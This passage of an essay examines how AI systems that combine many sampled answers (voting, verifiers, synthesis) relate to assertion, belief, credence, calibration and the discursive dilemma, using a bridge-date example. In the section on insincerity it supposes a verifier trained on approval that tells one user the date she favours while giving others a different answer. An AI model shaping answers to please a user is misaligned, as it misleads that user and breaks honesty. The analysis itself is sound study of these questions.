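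The natural reply is that human commitments also belong to a speaker who outlasts the moment of speaking. Someone who told a friend years ago that the bridge opened in 1932 still has to answer for the claim today, even if she has forgotten her reasons. Nobody holds the passing thoughts behind her sentence responsible, since they have ended, as the ten runs have. She both made the claim and inherits it, because she was there then and is here now. The conversation was also there both when the answer was given and when the follow-up was asked, since it began no later than the user's first question.

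This reply shows that short-lived events can produce the words of a longer-lived speaker. It doesn't deal with the forgery, because the conversation was also there when the operator inserted 1907. With people, we ask how a statement came about, so a forged signature doesn't bind the person it names. A defender of the conversation view could add a similar condition, that a line counts as the character's only if it arises in the way the character's turns normally do. This would admit a voted answer in a system that always votes, but exclude the inserted line. However, nobody can check this condition from the conversation alone, because doing so requires knowing how the system works and what its operator did.

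The woman also risks her reputation with her friend. The character can apologise for a wrong date, but Shanahan describes such a self as dormant whenever the user isn't writing to it, and it carries no record of its mistakes into the next conversation. It is therefore hard to see how the character could suffer consequences for being wrong, as Butlin and Viebahn think an asserter must be able to. If a user lost money by relying on 1932, only the operator could pay her back.

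## What an aggregate answer shows about belief

Regardless of who asserts that the bridge opened in 1932, a user may also want to know what the system believes about the date. Suppose six of ten samples give 1932, three give 1934 and one gives 1929. One could say that the model has a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) of 0.6 in 1932. One could also say that the model simply believes 1932, since it gives that date most often. Or the belief might belong to the composite system, which drew the samples and chose a date.

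These descriptions can conflict. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain tomorrow doesn't necessarily believe that it will rain, and would more likely say that it might. If 1932 had four votes and two other dates had three each, 1932 would be the most frequent answer with less than half the votes. A composite with a verifier can return a date that the model seldom gives.

All three assume that something in the system can have beliefs. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) grant that a model's internal states represent the world and ask what would make some of them beliefs. A belief is defective simply because it is false, but imagining falsely that you are the head chef of a French restaurant is not defective. They conclude that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs, but that further training for truthful answers can give its states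 the function that beliefs have. Butlin and Viebahn reach a similar conclusion about assertion.

### Reading a credence from probabilities

For models that do have beliefs, Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to measure their strength. Put the question "Is it the case that $p$?" to the model. Let $as(p)$ be the total probability of all the ways of assenting, such as "yes" or "indeed", and $ds(p)$ the total probability of all the ways of dissenting. The model's credence in $p$ is then

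$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Dividing by the combined probability of assent and dissent keeps evasive replies from lowering the result. Suppose the model assents with probability 0.48, dissents with probability 0.12, and otherwise replies that it can't discuss the matter. Its probability of assent is below one half, though it is four times as likely to assent as to dissent. The formula gives 0.48/0.60, or 0.8.

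On a yes-or-no question, a vote share estimates this quantity if one leaves out the evasions and samples from the model's unaltered probabilities. But the bridge votes came from an open question, and the two methods can give different results. The model might give 1932 in six runs out of ten and still answer yes nine times out of ten to "Did it open in 1932?", because the question suggests the date. It might also answer yes seven times out of ten to "Did it open in 1934?". Credences of 0.9 and 0.7 in incompatible dates are incoherent. Hofweber and colleagues allow for this because they treat coherence as a standard that a believer can fail to meet. Vote shares can't reveal this failure because they always add up to 1.

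Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, doubt that either method measures credences. They find it plausible that models have credences but think the evidence is inconclusive. Their most basic objection is that nobody has given a positive reason why a model's credence, if it has one, should be reflected in how often it gives an answer. A weighted coin that lands heads six times out of ten has no credence of 0.6 in anything, so a frequency measures confidence only if something further links the two.

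Keeling and Street also object that a model's probabilities attach to tokens, while credences attach to propositions. Deriving credences from token probabilities requires a rule, and they reject one with the same form as the formula above. That rule counts only "yes" and "no" because these words express an attitude to the proposition, but "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure" do too. Including them doesn't help, since there is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably" into one number.

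Hofweber and colleagues leave such words out so that the credence can be used to check them. A model should say "I am certain" only when its credence is high, and that check would be circular if the words helped to define the credence. That seems right, but leaving them out can give misleading results. Suppose a model answers "probably not" with probability 0.97, "yes" with 0.02 and "no" with 0.01. The formula gives it a credence of two thirds in something it nearly always calls unlikely. The formula is a sensible measure only where plain yeses and noes take up most of the probability.

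The results also shift with the wording of the question and with the settings. "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" ask the same thing, but a model can give them different probabilities, and nothing makes one wording the right one. As for settings, take a model that answers in a single token, with probability 0.6 for one answer and 0.4 for the other at temperature 1. At temperature $T$ the first answer's probability becomes

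$$\frac{0.6^{1/T}}{0.6^{1/T} + 0.4^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 0.5$ this is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), so the split is about 0.69 to 0.31. At $T = 2$ it is about 0.55 to 0.45, and as $T$ approaches zero the first answer's share approaches 1. Changing the temperature doesn't change the model's weights, so if a credence is a state of the model, at most one of these numbers can be the model's credence.

Keeling and Street suggest avoiding this last problem by sampling from the whole vocabulary at the temperature used in training, usually 1. They accept that this removes the distortion, though it doesn't supply the missing reason to treat the frequencies as credences. The restriction also rules out the vote shares of many working systems, which run at other temperatures or ignore unlikely tokens.

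Calibration is one place to look for the missing reason. A model is calibrated if, for instance, answers that make up 70% of its samples are right 70% of the time. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that base models, which have only learned to predict text, tend to be calibrated even when different wordings of the same answer are counted together. This connects their answer frequencies to the truth, but it doesn't prove that the models have credences, because, as Keeling and Street note, researchers in the field recognise that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person.

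The finding also fits awkwardly with Hofweber and colleagues' argument, because frequencies look most like credences in models that, on their account, have no beliefs. *Trained on Tokens* reports that later training and step-by-step reasoning can each break the calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models and found that tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but increased a standard measure of calibration error by 13.1%.

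### Whether one number predicts what a model does

Another approach is to ask whether a belief explains many different outputs, instead of equating it with any single one. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a model's degree of belief as a hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, which each answer reflects imperfectly. If the model behaves as though it had beliefs, an observer who infers $z$ from some of its answers should be able to predict the rest.

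They used 500 cases in each of three domains. The models had to decide whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For every case, each model answered 16 prompts at temperature 1. Three asked in different ways how likely something was, and 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. For decision $j$, Smolin and Wilder assumed that the chance of the model choosing to act depends on $z$ through

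$$\log\frac{P_j}{1-P_j} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

where $P_j$ is that chance and $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are constants for the prompt. With $\beta_j$ above zero, a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. This restriction keeps the test from being empty, since with no limit on the link between belief and action, a single number could encode any behaviour at all.

Many of the decisions were the same problem in different words. A model might be told to act if the probability exceeds one third, that missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or that it can bet at odds of 2 to 1. Someone who maximises expected gain would make the same choice in all three cases.

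With the most capable models, the inferred belief ranked pairs of held-out answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It also accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. For the strongest models, predictions stayed accurate even when the decision's framing or domain was new to the observer. Using two hidden numbers instead of one didn't noticeably improve the predictions. Weaker models did much worse, and they often needed a higher probability to act when the prompt described the action as a bet. For the best models, just asking for a probability recovered over 90% of the full method's predictive power.

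This answers part of Keeling and Street's complaint, because it ties a number to a pattern of choices and not just to the frequency of one reply. It doesn't show that anything inside the model functions as a belief, and Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that models believe anything. The evidence also covers only one-off choices about a single uncertain fact.

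Their last experiment bears on combined answers. They had two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, reason about a case five separate times, then sampled several probability estimates from the end of each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So once a run has reasoned its way to a view, it has, to a fair degree, its own belief, which can differ from that of another run of the same model on the same question.

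If that is right, the split over the bridge may describe a population of believers rather than a single belief of strength 0.6. Six runs may each have ended up confident of 1932, and four confident of another date. The 0.6 would then be like the share of a town that thinks the mayor should resign, which can be 60% even if no resident is 60% in favour.

### Whether the composite can believe anything

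Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* discusses two theories of belief that treat a composite very differently. Interpretationists, such as Dennett, attribute beliefs to a system wherever doing so best explains its complex behaviour, whatever is going on inside it. Representationalists require an internal state that represents the claim and plays the right part in causing the system's behaviour.

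For an interpretationist, a composite of ten runs and some counting code can have beliefs if its outputs are coherent, and voting could help make them so. A vote returns the likelier decision more often than a single run does, so the composite switches more sharply from not acting to acting as the inferred belief rises. Smolin and Wilder, who tested only individual models, also observed sharper switching in the stronger ones. A voting system given the same 16 prompts might well look like a steadier believer than the model inside it. But its answers to related questions could still be inconsistent, even if its answer to each one is steady.

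Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs, because small changes in a prompt can produce very different behaviour. One reply they consider is that each session is a separate agent with its own beliefs. On that view, the ten samples would come from ten short-lived agents, and the composite's steady answer of 1932 would mask their disagreement. An interpretationist who looks only at the composite's behaviour could accept this and still say that the composite believes the answer is 1932, just as a government can have a settled policy on which its ministers disagree.

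On a representationalist view, the composite has a belief only if something inside it represents what is believed. After a vote, the program's memory contains a tally with six marks beside 1932. The tally causes the system to answer 1932, but it represents how the samples came out, not when the bridge opened. The program also draws no conclusions from it, such as that the bridge was standing in 1933. Similarly, a clerk's tally of ballots is not a belief in the winning candidate's policies. The states most like beliefs about the bridge are inside the individual runs, so on this theory a voting composite has no belief beyond those of its parts. The result is different under synthesis, because the final call has its own states that represent the date and shape the answer.

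### The bridge under four conditions

A plain belief is easiest to attribute to the model when all ten samples give 1932, because every run agrees with the issued answer. Even so, this doesn't show that the model's probability for 1932 is 1. If it were 0.74, all ten samples would still give 1932 about one time in twenty.

The 6-3-1 split gives only a rough estimate of the model's probability of answering 1932, since six out of ten is compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with any probability from about 0.26 to 0.88. Even if that probability were known exactly, it would be hard to convert into a credence of the composite. If the model's true probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a vote of ten would return 1932 about 84% of the time, so reading credence from the frequency of the composite's own answers would give 0.84 instead of 0.6. With a thousand samples per vote, it would give practically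 1. This credence would rise without any new evidence about the bridge, which is a strong reason not to treat the frequency of the composite's answers as its degree of belief.

In the third condition, the samples split as before, but a verifier picks one that gives 1934. In the fourth, a final model call reads the samples and writes "Finished in 1932, opened in 1934". The table lists what each candidate speaker would believe about the opening, supposing that a model run can have beliefs.

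| Candidate | Unanimous vote | 6-3-1 vote | Verifier picks 1934 | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output distribution | Strongly favours 1932 | Probably favours 1932 | Probably favours 1932 | Probably favours 1932 |
| Selector | Not present | Not present | 1934 if it judges dates, nothing if it scores style | Not present |
| Final call | Not present | Not present | Not present | 1934 |
| Composite, for an interpretationist | 1932 | 1932, if its other behaviour fits | 1934, if its other behaviour fits | 1934, if its other behaviour fits |
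| Composite, for a representationalist | Nothing beyond what its runs believe | Nothing beyond what its runs believe | Nothing beyond what its parts believe | At most what the final call believes |
| Character in the conversation | 1932 | 1932, without doubt unless the record includes the split | 1934 | 1934 |
| Operator | No view | No view | No view | No view |

The row for the output distribution barely changes after the first column, because the aggregator can't alter what the model tends to say in a single run. But the answer the user receives changes from 1932 to 1934. If the system's belief lies in the output distribution, the last two systems tell the user something other than what they believe.

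### Saying 1934 when most samples say 1932

A speaker is insincere if she asserts what she doesn't believe. The case against the system with a verifier is that most of its samples give 1932, so it believes the answer is 1932, yet it tells the user 1934.

The formula for credence can't settle whether this is right. Hofweber and colleagues say that it measures only "revealed belief", meaning what a model's answers to questions reveal, and that it fails for any model that has learned to lie. To identify a lie, we need evidence of what the speaker believes other than the statement itself. The hidden samples may not provide that evidence, because they are also answers to the user's question, and it isn't obvious why a discarded answer should reveal the system's belief better than the one it issued.

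On the innocent reading, the verifier corrected the belief. If someone first thinks "1932", checks an archive and then says "1934", it would be odd to call her insincere just because most of her early guesses were different. If the verifier compared the samples' claims with a reliable record, the samples are like those early guesses and 1934 is the considered view.

"It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds odd because, as Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assertion and Belief*, asserting something represents the speaker as believing it. If the majority of the samples were the system's belief, then "The bridge opened in 1934, but most of my samples gave 1932" should sound just as odd. It sounds more like a researcher's honest note about her early drafts. This favours treating the samples as material for a belief rather than as the belief itself, though the evidence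 is modest because our intuitions about such sentences developed among human speakers.

Zheng and colleagues also describe a woman who has inspected a glass skywalk and has good grounds to call it safe, but still finds herself stepping back from the edge. She can say "The skywalk is safe, but I do not believe it is" and have support for both halves. A verifier with good evidence for 1934, attached to a model that keeps producing 1932, is more like her than like a liar. Her case also suggests that the correction may be incomplete, since she can give the right answer and still step back.

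The system's other behavior can show how far the correction extends. Suppose a user asks in 2033 whether the bridge has already had its centenary. If the verifier checks dates, the system should say no, consistent with a 1934 opening. If the verifier scores style, it may have picked the 1934 sample only for its neat layout, and the next neatly laid-out sample may use 1932 and say yes. In that case, 1934 was neither a lie nor a corrected belief, because the choice had nothing to do with the date. An interpretationist would then have little reason to say that the composite believes the bridge opened in 1934.

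Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's unstable answers might come from a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, in which case they would be evidence of lying rather than of having no beliefs. A verifier trained on approval could give a composite something like that aim. For instance, if a user mentions that her grandfather cut the ribbon in 1934, the verifier may favour samples that give that year, while the same system returns 1932 to everyone else. That pattern would be much stronger evidence of insincerity than the split, since it suggests that the system can tell users what it otherwise treats as true but departs from it to please one of them. Even so, the verifier could reward agreement without representing 1934 as false.

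### What a confidence report should disclose

A vote share of 60% doesn't show that a claim has a 60% chance of being true, though many users would take "60% confident" to mean that. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) measured how well agreement among samples predicted whether the majority was right, in twelve combinations of models and tests. The correlation was positive in all of them but never above 0.6. In one comparison, GPT-4.1's majority answer was wrong 48% of the time even when at least 80% of its samples agreed. With Bahuguna's small Llama model, the answers with the most agreement were right less often than those with little, and he says he can't explain why.

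A share can also understate how reliable an answer is. *Trained on Tokens* found that on grade-school word problems solved with step-by-step reasoning, the most common answer was almost always right, even though its share was well below 100%. Reporting the share as the system's reliability would overstate it in one subject and understate it in another. Testing the system on similar questions with known answers would correct this. If answers with a share near 60% turned out right 85% of the time, 85% is the figure to give the user, along with the kind of question it came from.

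The meaning of a share depends on how the system produced the samples. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compares 74,944 samples from the same models with reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to be the same when reasoning was on. Agreement then does less to rule out a shared mistake, so an operator who turns reasoning on can't keep using the old table of shares and success rates.

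The meaning of an aggregate answer changes even more when the participants see each other's answers. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) followed a panel through three rounds of debate. Before the debate, the majority was wrong in 24 cases, and in 16 of them a split vote gave some warning. Afterwards, it was wrong in 22 cases, and the vote was unanimous in all of them. Accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%, while the share of unanimous verdicts rose by 60 percentage points. It is therefore misleading to tell a user that "all ten agreed" if the ten had already read one another's answers.

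An honest report for the 6-3-1 vote might read: "Six of ten separate attempts gave 1932, three gave 1934 and one gave 1929. In tests on similar questions, answers with this much agreement were right about 85% of the time." If the system issued the verifier's answer instead, the report should also state that most attempts gave another date and explain what the verifier checked. A success rate for votes wouldn't apply to that answer, because it didn't win the vote. The operator would have to test how often the verifier is right when its choice differs from the majority's.

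Publishing the counts also helps outsiders. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) found that stored results showing only whether each answer was right or wrong determine a vote's accuracy only within wide limits. With complete counts of each answer, anyone can calculate that accuracy exactly for the stored samples.

Asking the model to describe its own uncertainty takes less computation, but the description may not report how its answers split. *SelfReflect* (2025) tested whether 20 models could summarize the different answers they were inclined to give, such as "most likely 1932, possibly 1934". It concluded that honest summaries are possible if the system first draws separate samples and works from them. A system that votes has already drawn those samples, so there is little reason to discard them and ask the model to guess the split. In Smolin and Wilder's results, stated probabilities also have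 some value, but for predicting what a model will decide rather than how often it is right.

### How people sample their own opinions

People also give different answers on different occasions, and the psychologist Asher Koriat has proposed that human confidence works rather like a vote share. In his model, a person who has to accept or reject a statement draws a handful of considerations from memory, such as associations, hunches and half-remembered examples. She goes with the side that more of them support, and her confidence depends on how consistently they supported it. One version has her draw at most seven considerations and stop early if three in a row agree. If $p$ is the proportion in favour of one side and $q$ the proportion in favour of the other, the index of consistency is

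$$1 - \sqrt{pq}$$

The index is 1 when every consideration agrees and 0.5 when they split evenly. A six-to-four split gives 0.51, which is close to the minimum.

*Confidence in one's social beliefs* (Koriat and Adiv, 2012) tested the model on 41 psychology students. The students judged 60 statements, such as "Old people are a heavy burden on society", as true or false six times over two days, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 each time. When a student's answers to a statement varied but one was more common, confidence averaged 66.45 for the more common answer and 56.59 for the other. Students also repeated 96.88% of the first-round answers they were more confident about, and 85.54% of the rest.

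Human confidence and voting over samples also share a weakness. According to Koriat and Adiv, people treat their confidence as a judgement about whether a statement is true, but it reflects how well the considerations in their heads agree. Someone whose memories all come from the same mistaken source will feel sure for the same reason that ten samples from a badly informed model will all agree. The experiment can't show how often this happens, because its statements had no official right answers.

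But a person can feel doubt while making a single judgement. A student who gave her less usual answer was less confident at that moment, without having to see her five other attempts. In its minority runs, however, Bahuguna's Qwen model was almost certain of its answer by the time it wrote it down. A verifier that returns one of these runs can give the user the answer "1934" with none of the hesitation that a person tends to feel when she gives her less usual answer. On this point, small models are a poor guide to the strongest ones, whose stated probabilities predicted their decisions well in Smolin and Wilder's tests.

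Averaging one person's answers can also make them more accurate. In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people to guess figures such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States, and then, without warning, to guess again. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either guess. A second guess made immediately helped about a tenth as much as another person's guess, and one made three weeks later helped about a third as much, presumably because people had partly forgotten their first answer.

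Averaging a model's numerical samples works for the same reason, since errors in opposite directions cancel. Waiting three weeks between samples doesn't help, though, because separate runs already have no memory of each other. To make the samples differ more, a developer has to change something else, such as the wording of the question or the documents the model can search.

The comparison with people is weakest on the question of who believes the result. A woman who guesses 30% and later 40% can look at both, decide on 35% and bet on it the next day, and we would then say that she believes it. When code averages two samples in the same way, neither run receives the 35%. Unless the system stores the number and uses it in later answers, it affects only the user, who may be the first to believe it.

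## Consistent samples, inconsistent majorities

Users often ask several connected questions, and a system that takes a separate majority vote on each can give contradictory answers even when every sample is consistent. Suppose each of three samples labels three statements about the bridge true or false: that the builders finished it in 1932 ($p$), that it opened in the year they finished it ($q$), and that $p$ and $q$ are both true. In sample 1, the builders finished the bridge in 1932 and it opened that year. In sample 2, they finished it in 1932 but it opened in 1934. In sample 3, they finished it in 1934 and it opened that year.

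| | Finished in 1932 ($p$) | Opened the year they finished it ($q$) | Both ($p$ and $q$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | True | True | True |
| Sample 2 | True | False | False |
| Sample 3 | False | True | False |
| Majority | True | True | False |

The system gives the user three answers: the builders finished in 1932, the bridge opened the same year, and these two statements aren't both true. No sample gave all three, and they can't all be true. Interpretationists attribute beliefs to a composite only if its outputs are coherent, so contradictions like this one count against the composite having beliefs.

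### From a courtroom to a theorem

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this problem in 1986 in work on courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, retell their example of three judges who hear a claim for breach of contract. The defendant is liable if and only if the contract was valid and he broke it. One judge accepts both points. The second accepts only that the contract was valid, and the third only that the defendant did what such a contract would forbid. The defendant wins by two votes to one if the court votes on liability, but loses if it votes on each point and draws the conclusion from the results. Legal writers call this the doctrinal paradox. The general problem, called the discursive dilemma, can affect any group that reasons about connected questions.

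Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, mentions versions of the dilemma from the 1920s and 1950s and shows that it has the same structure as Condorcet's voting paradox, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. He proves that majority voting guarantees consistent answers only if the links between the answers can be written as conditions that each involve at most two answers. With an odd number of samples, any two majorities share at least one sample, so two winning answers can contradict each other only if that sample contradicts itself. But three majorities may have no sample in common. In the table, $p$, $q$ and the denial of "both" have two supporters each, but no sample supports all three.

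Other ways of counting don't avoid the problem. List and Pettit consider any rule that turns individual judgments on $p$, $q$, "$p$ and $q$" and its negation into collective ones. They prove that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of consistent individual judgments.
- It treats all individuals alike.
- It treats all statements alike, so its verdict on a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and in the same way for each.
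- Its verdicts are complete (it accepts every statement or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and closed under deduction (it accepts whatever follows from the statements it accepts).

The three samples show why. Since $p$, $q$ and "not both" have two supporters each, a rule that treats samples and statements alike must accept all three or none. Accepting all three is contradictory. If the rule accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "both", which implies $p$, a statement it has rejected.

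Combining numerical estimates can produce a similar inconsistency. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, imagine three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output, which is the product of the other two. Each expert's figures multiply correctly. The median estimates are €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers, which would make total output €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of total output is €2,900 billion. The means don't multiply correctly either. A system that takes the median of each figure separately could therefore publish an inconsistent forecast.

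### How coherent frequencies become contradictory answers

The vote shares in the bridge example are 2/3 for $p$, 2/3 for $q$ and 1/3 for both. These shares are coherent as probabilities. They are the probabilities we get if the three samples' histories of the bridge are equally likely, since the builders finished in 1932 in two of them, the bridge opened the same year in two, and both statements hold in one. The contradiction appears only when the system turns every share above one half into a yes and every share below it into a no.

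A stricter threshold would prevent this. List and Pettit cite a result that, with $k$ statements (not counting negations separately), a system's answers can't contradict one another if it accepts only what more than $(k-1)/k$ of the samples support. With three statements, the threshold is two thirds. Every consistent sample must reject at least one of $p$, $q$ and "not both", so at least a third of the samples must reject the same one, which then can't pass. The drawback is that the system may give no answer, as in the bridge example, where none of the statements passes.

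Drawing more samples can make the contradiction more likely. Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, study how often it occurs, including when all the votes come independently from one distribution, as repeated samples do. Two of the distributions they use as examples are:

| | Both true | Only $p$ true | Only $q$ true | Neither true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
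| Second model | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

With three samples, the majorities contradict one another only if the system draws one sample of each of the first three kinds. The chance of that is $6 \times 0.32^3$, or about 20%, for the first model and about 6% for the second. With 101 samples, the chance of contradictory majorities rises to over 99% for the first model and falls to about 0.2% for the second. As the number of samples grows, the majority converges on the model's most likely answer to each statement, and for the first model those answers are yes, yes and no.

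Dietrich and List prove that contradictions disappear in large groups if the members judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong on every question. The majorities then converge on the truth, which is consistent. But suppose both statements about the bridge are true. The first model is right about each of them 64% of the time but right about "both" only 32% of the time, so it doesn't meet the accuracy condition. If a model's errors on the two statements were independent, it would have to be right about each more than about 71% of the time to be right about "both" more often than not.

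So far, every sample has answered all three questions together. The vote shares must then be coherent, because they are averages of consistent sets of answers. If the system asks each question in a separate prompt, no run has to make its answer consistent with the others, and even the shares can be incoherent. For example, most runs might say yes to 1932 in one prompt and to 1934 in another. In a real case from Betz and Richardson (2022), *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, an older language model answered in separate prompts that Warsaw is north of Berlin, Berlin is north of Paris, and Paris is north of Warsaw. A stricter threshold for each answer or more samples might not fix this, because the model may be almost certain of all three answers.

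### A model trained on many consistent authors

Betz and Richardson suspected that such contradictions come partly from training. A model that learns to match how often its training texts affirm each sentence is in effect combining their authors' votes on each sentence separately, so it could contradict itself even if no author did.

To test this, Betz and Richardson simulated 120 groups of 5, 15 or 25 authors and trained a separate small model from scratch on each group's texts. The authors wrote in an artificial language with 200 names and two relations, which can be read as comparing the heights of 200 tennis players. Each author had a consistent ranking of some of the players and wrote only what followed from it. To measure a model's degree of belief in a sentence such as "player 2 is taller than player 3", the researchers blanked out the relation and took the probability the model gave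 to "taller".

They compared this number with the authors' vote ratio, in which an author counted as 1 for accepting the sentence, 0 for rejecting it, and one half for having no view or being unable to express it. Where more than two thirds of the authors could express a view, the typical gap was between 0.10 and 0.16. Where none could, the vote ratio was always one half, and the typical gap was between 0.34 and 0.44. The largest possible gap in these cases is 0.5, so the models' numbers were often close to 0 or 1 even though no author could express a view.

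Betz and Richardson looked for contradictions in sets of three sentences that can't all be true, such as A being taller than B, B taller than C, and C taller than A. Some models violated this constraint in as many as one in five sets. Models tended to have more violations when their authors' vote ratios did too, with a correlation of 0.54. The test is strict, because it counts a violation whenever the two lowest degrees of belief add up to more than 1. Three degrees of 2/3 fail, for example, though they are coherent as probabilities. The one-in-five rate therefore includes some beliefs that become contradictory only when rounded, and a few that wouldn't be contradictory even then.

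Betz and Richardson then trained each model on its own writing. At each of 600 steps, a model received sentences it strongly believed and continued them, often by drawing conclusions from what it had just written. The program kept sentences from the texts the model rated most probable, and the model trained on those. For groups of 15 authors who disagreed widely and left many of their beliefs unstated, the rate of violations fell from roughly 15% to under 4%. More training on the authors' original texts brought no comparable improvement. Betz and Richardson suggest that the models sometimes wrote down a consequence of their beliefs that they had considered unlikely, and that training on it brought their beliefs closer together. The models' degrees of belief first moved towards one half but then grew more definite again, so vagueness doesn't explain the improvement.

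Betz and Richardson's experiment concerns how a model combines authors during training. They didn't take votes over sampled answers, and they leave open whether their explanation holds for models trained on natural language. There also seems to be little direct evidence on how often votes over a modern model's samples contradict one another. The arithmetic of the dilemma is the same for authors and for samples, but the dilemma will seldom arise in a system whose samples mostly agree.

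### What it costs to restore consistency

Only four sets of answers to the three questions about the bridge are consistent. Three of them are the sets the samples gave, and each differs from the majority on one question. The fourth, which answers no to all three, differs from the majority on two. Any repair that answers every question therefore has to go against the majority on at least one.

One repair is to vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from the results. Here the majority accepts both $p$ and $q$, so the system concludes that the bridge was finished and opened in 1932, although two of the three samples deny it. List and Pettit's workplace example shows that this method can even accept a conclusion that every voter rejects. Three employees vote on whether a danger is serious, whether a safety device would work, and whether they can bear the pay cut that would fund it.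 Each point wins two to one, so the group accepts the pay cut, but every employee rejects the pay cut because each rejects one of the points.

The result also depends on what the developer treats as a premise. Suppose the system votes on the year the builders finished and the year the bridge opened. Two samples give 1932 for the first, and two give 1934 for the second. The system now reports "Finished in 1932, opened in 1934" and concludes that the bridge didn't open in the year they finished it. The samples haven't changed, but the user reads a different opening date because the developer chose different questions. Dietrich and List warn that in a complex system such as the climate there may be no clear way to tell premises from conclusions.

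Voting on whole sets of answers avoids having to choose premises. Each sample's complete set counts as one vote, and the most frequent set wins. In the bridge example, all three sets tie with one vote each. Ties become more common as questions are added, because the number of possible sets grows quickly; ten independent yes-or-no questions allow 1,024. The system could instead return the consistent set that disagrees with the samples on the fewest answers in total. This doesn't require any two samples to match exactly, though here the three sets still tie, at four disagreements each. With either method, changing a sample's answer about when the builders finished can change the system's answer about when the bridge opened.

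That is a serious drawback for a committee. Dietrich and List prove that if the verdict on one question can depend on votes about another, some member can sometimes get her way by misreporting her views. A run with no information about the vote has no basis for misreporting strategically, so the drawback is smaller for a system that combines samples.

Selecting one complete sample takes very little computation, and the answers are as consistent as that sample. Sometimes the selected sample can also agree with the majority on every statement. List and Pettit describe groups whose members can be lined up so that, for every statement, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. If the number of members is odd, the one in the middle always agrees with the majority. When the samples can't be lined up this way, the selector has to overrule a majority, and a selector that scores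 style may do so for no good reason. If the system answers a later question from a different sample, that answer may also conflict with the earlier ones.

A synthesizer can look for the reason behind the conflict. It might find that sample 3 gives no source for its 1934 completion date, drop that date and keep the other samples' claim that the builders finished in 1932. But nothing guarantees that its new set of answers will be consistent or close to the samples' answers. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) provides some evidence on what synthesis adds. It had panels of several models look for faulty steps in chains of reasoning. A majority vote found only 38% to 63% of the faults, because the models seldom picked out exactly the same step. Listing every fault that any model reported brought most of the improvement. Letting the models deliberate or consolidate their reports beat that list in four of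 six panels, but the main benefit was a single organised verdict without duplicates. The scoring ignored explanations and dissent, so it can't show whether the models resolved their conflicts well.

Of these repairs, revision by a synthesizer makes the composite look most like a single believer, provided the synthesizer keeps its earlier answers and checks new ones against them. List and Pettit describe a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and it risks contradicting itself if it ignores its earlier promises. Premise voting also prevents contradictions, but only between propositions that the developer has connected in the code, much as a spreadsheet keeps a total equal to the sum of its rows. Under selection, the consistency comes from the run that wrote the chosen sample. Even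 under synthesis, the beliefs may belong to the final call, since it does the revising.

A conversation gives any aggregator a little of this ability, because later samples are generated with the earlier answers in context. Once those answers include that the builders finished in 1932 and that the bridge opened the same year, most new samples will probably agree with both. The order of the questions therefore affects the answers. A user who asks those two questions first may then be told that the bridge opened in 1932, while a user who starts by asking when it opened will be told 1934, so the two conversations can contradict each other even if each is consistent.

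### Inconsistent people and inconsistent systems

Some would conclude that a system whose answers contradict one another has no beliefs of its own, because beliefs are supposed to guide action. List and Pettit reject letting a group hold contradictory judgments, partly because it is hard to see how such judgments could guide the group's actions. If a town council wants to put the opening year on a plaque, the system's first two answers support engraving 1932, and the third counts against it.

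But people contradict themselves too, and we don't conclude that they believe nothing. List and Pettit remark that individuals won't often meet the standards of consistency and completeness in their theorem. Some inconsistency may even be reasonable. The philosopher David Makinson pointed out in 1965 that an author can believe every statement in her book and still write in the preface that it must contain mistakes. Even if each of 300 statements is very likely to be true, it can be very unlikely that all of them are. This excuse is much weaker in the bridge example, where the system affirms only two statements and then denies that both are true.

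The response to a discovered contradiction matters more. A woman who notices that she has said all three things about the bridge will normally give one up and not repeat it the next day. A program that only counts votes doesn't revise its answers, so if it puts the same questions to the first of Liu and Xia's example models again, with 101 samples per vote, it will almost certainly contradict itself in the same way. The comparison with people therefore supports a system that revises its answers, but not one that only counts them. Betz and Richardson's models are more like the woman, because writing out the consequences of their beliefs led them, after further training, to change those beliefs.

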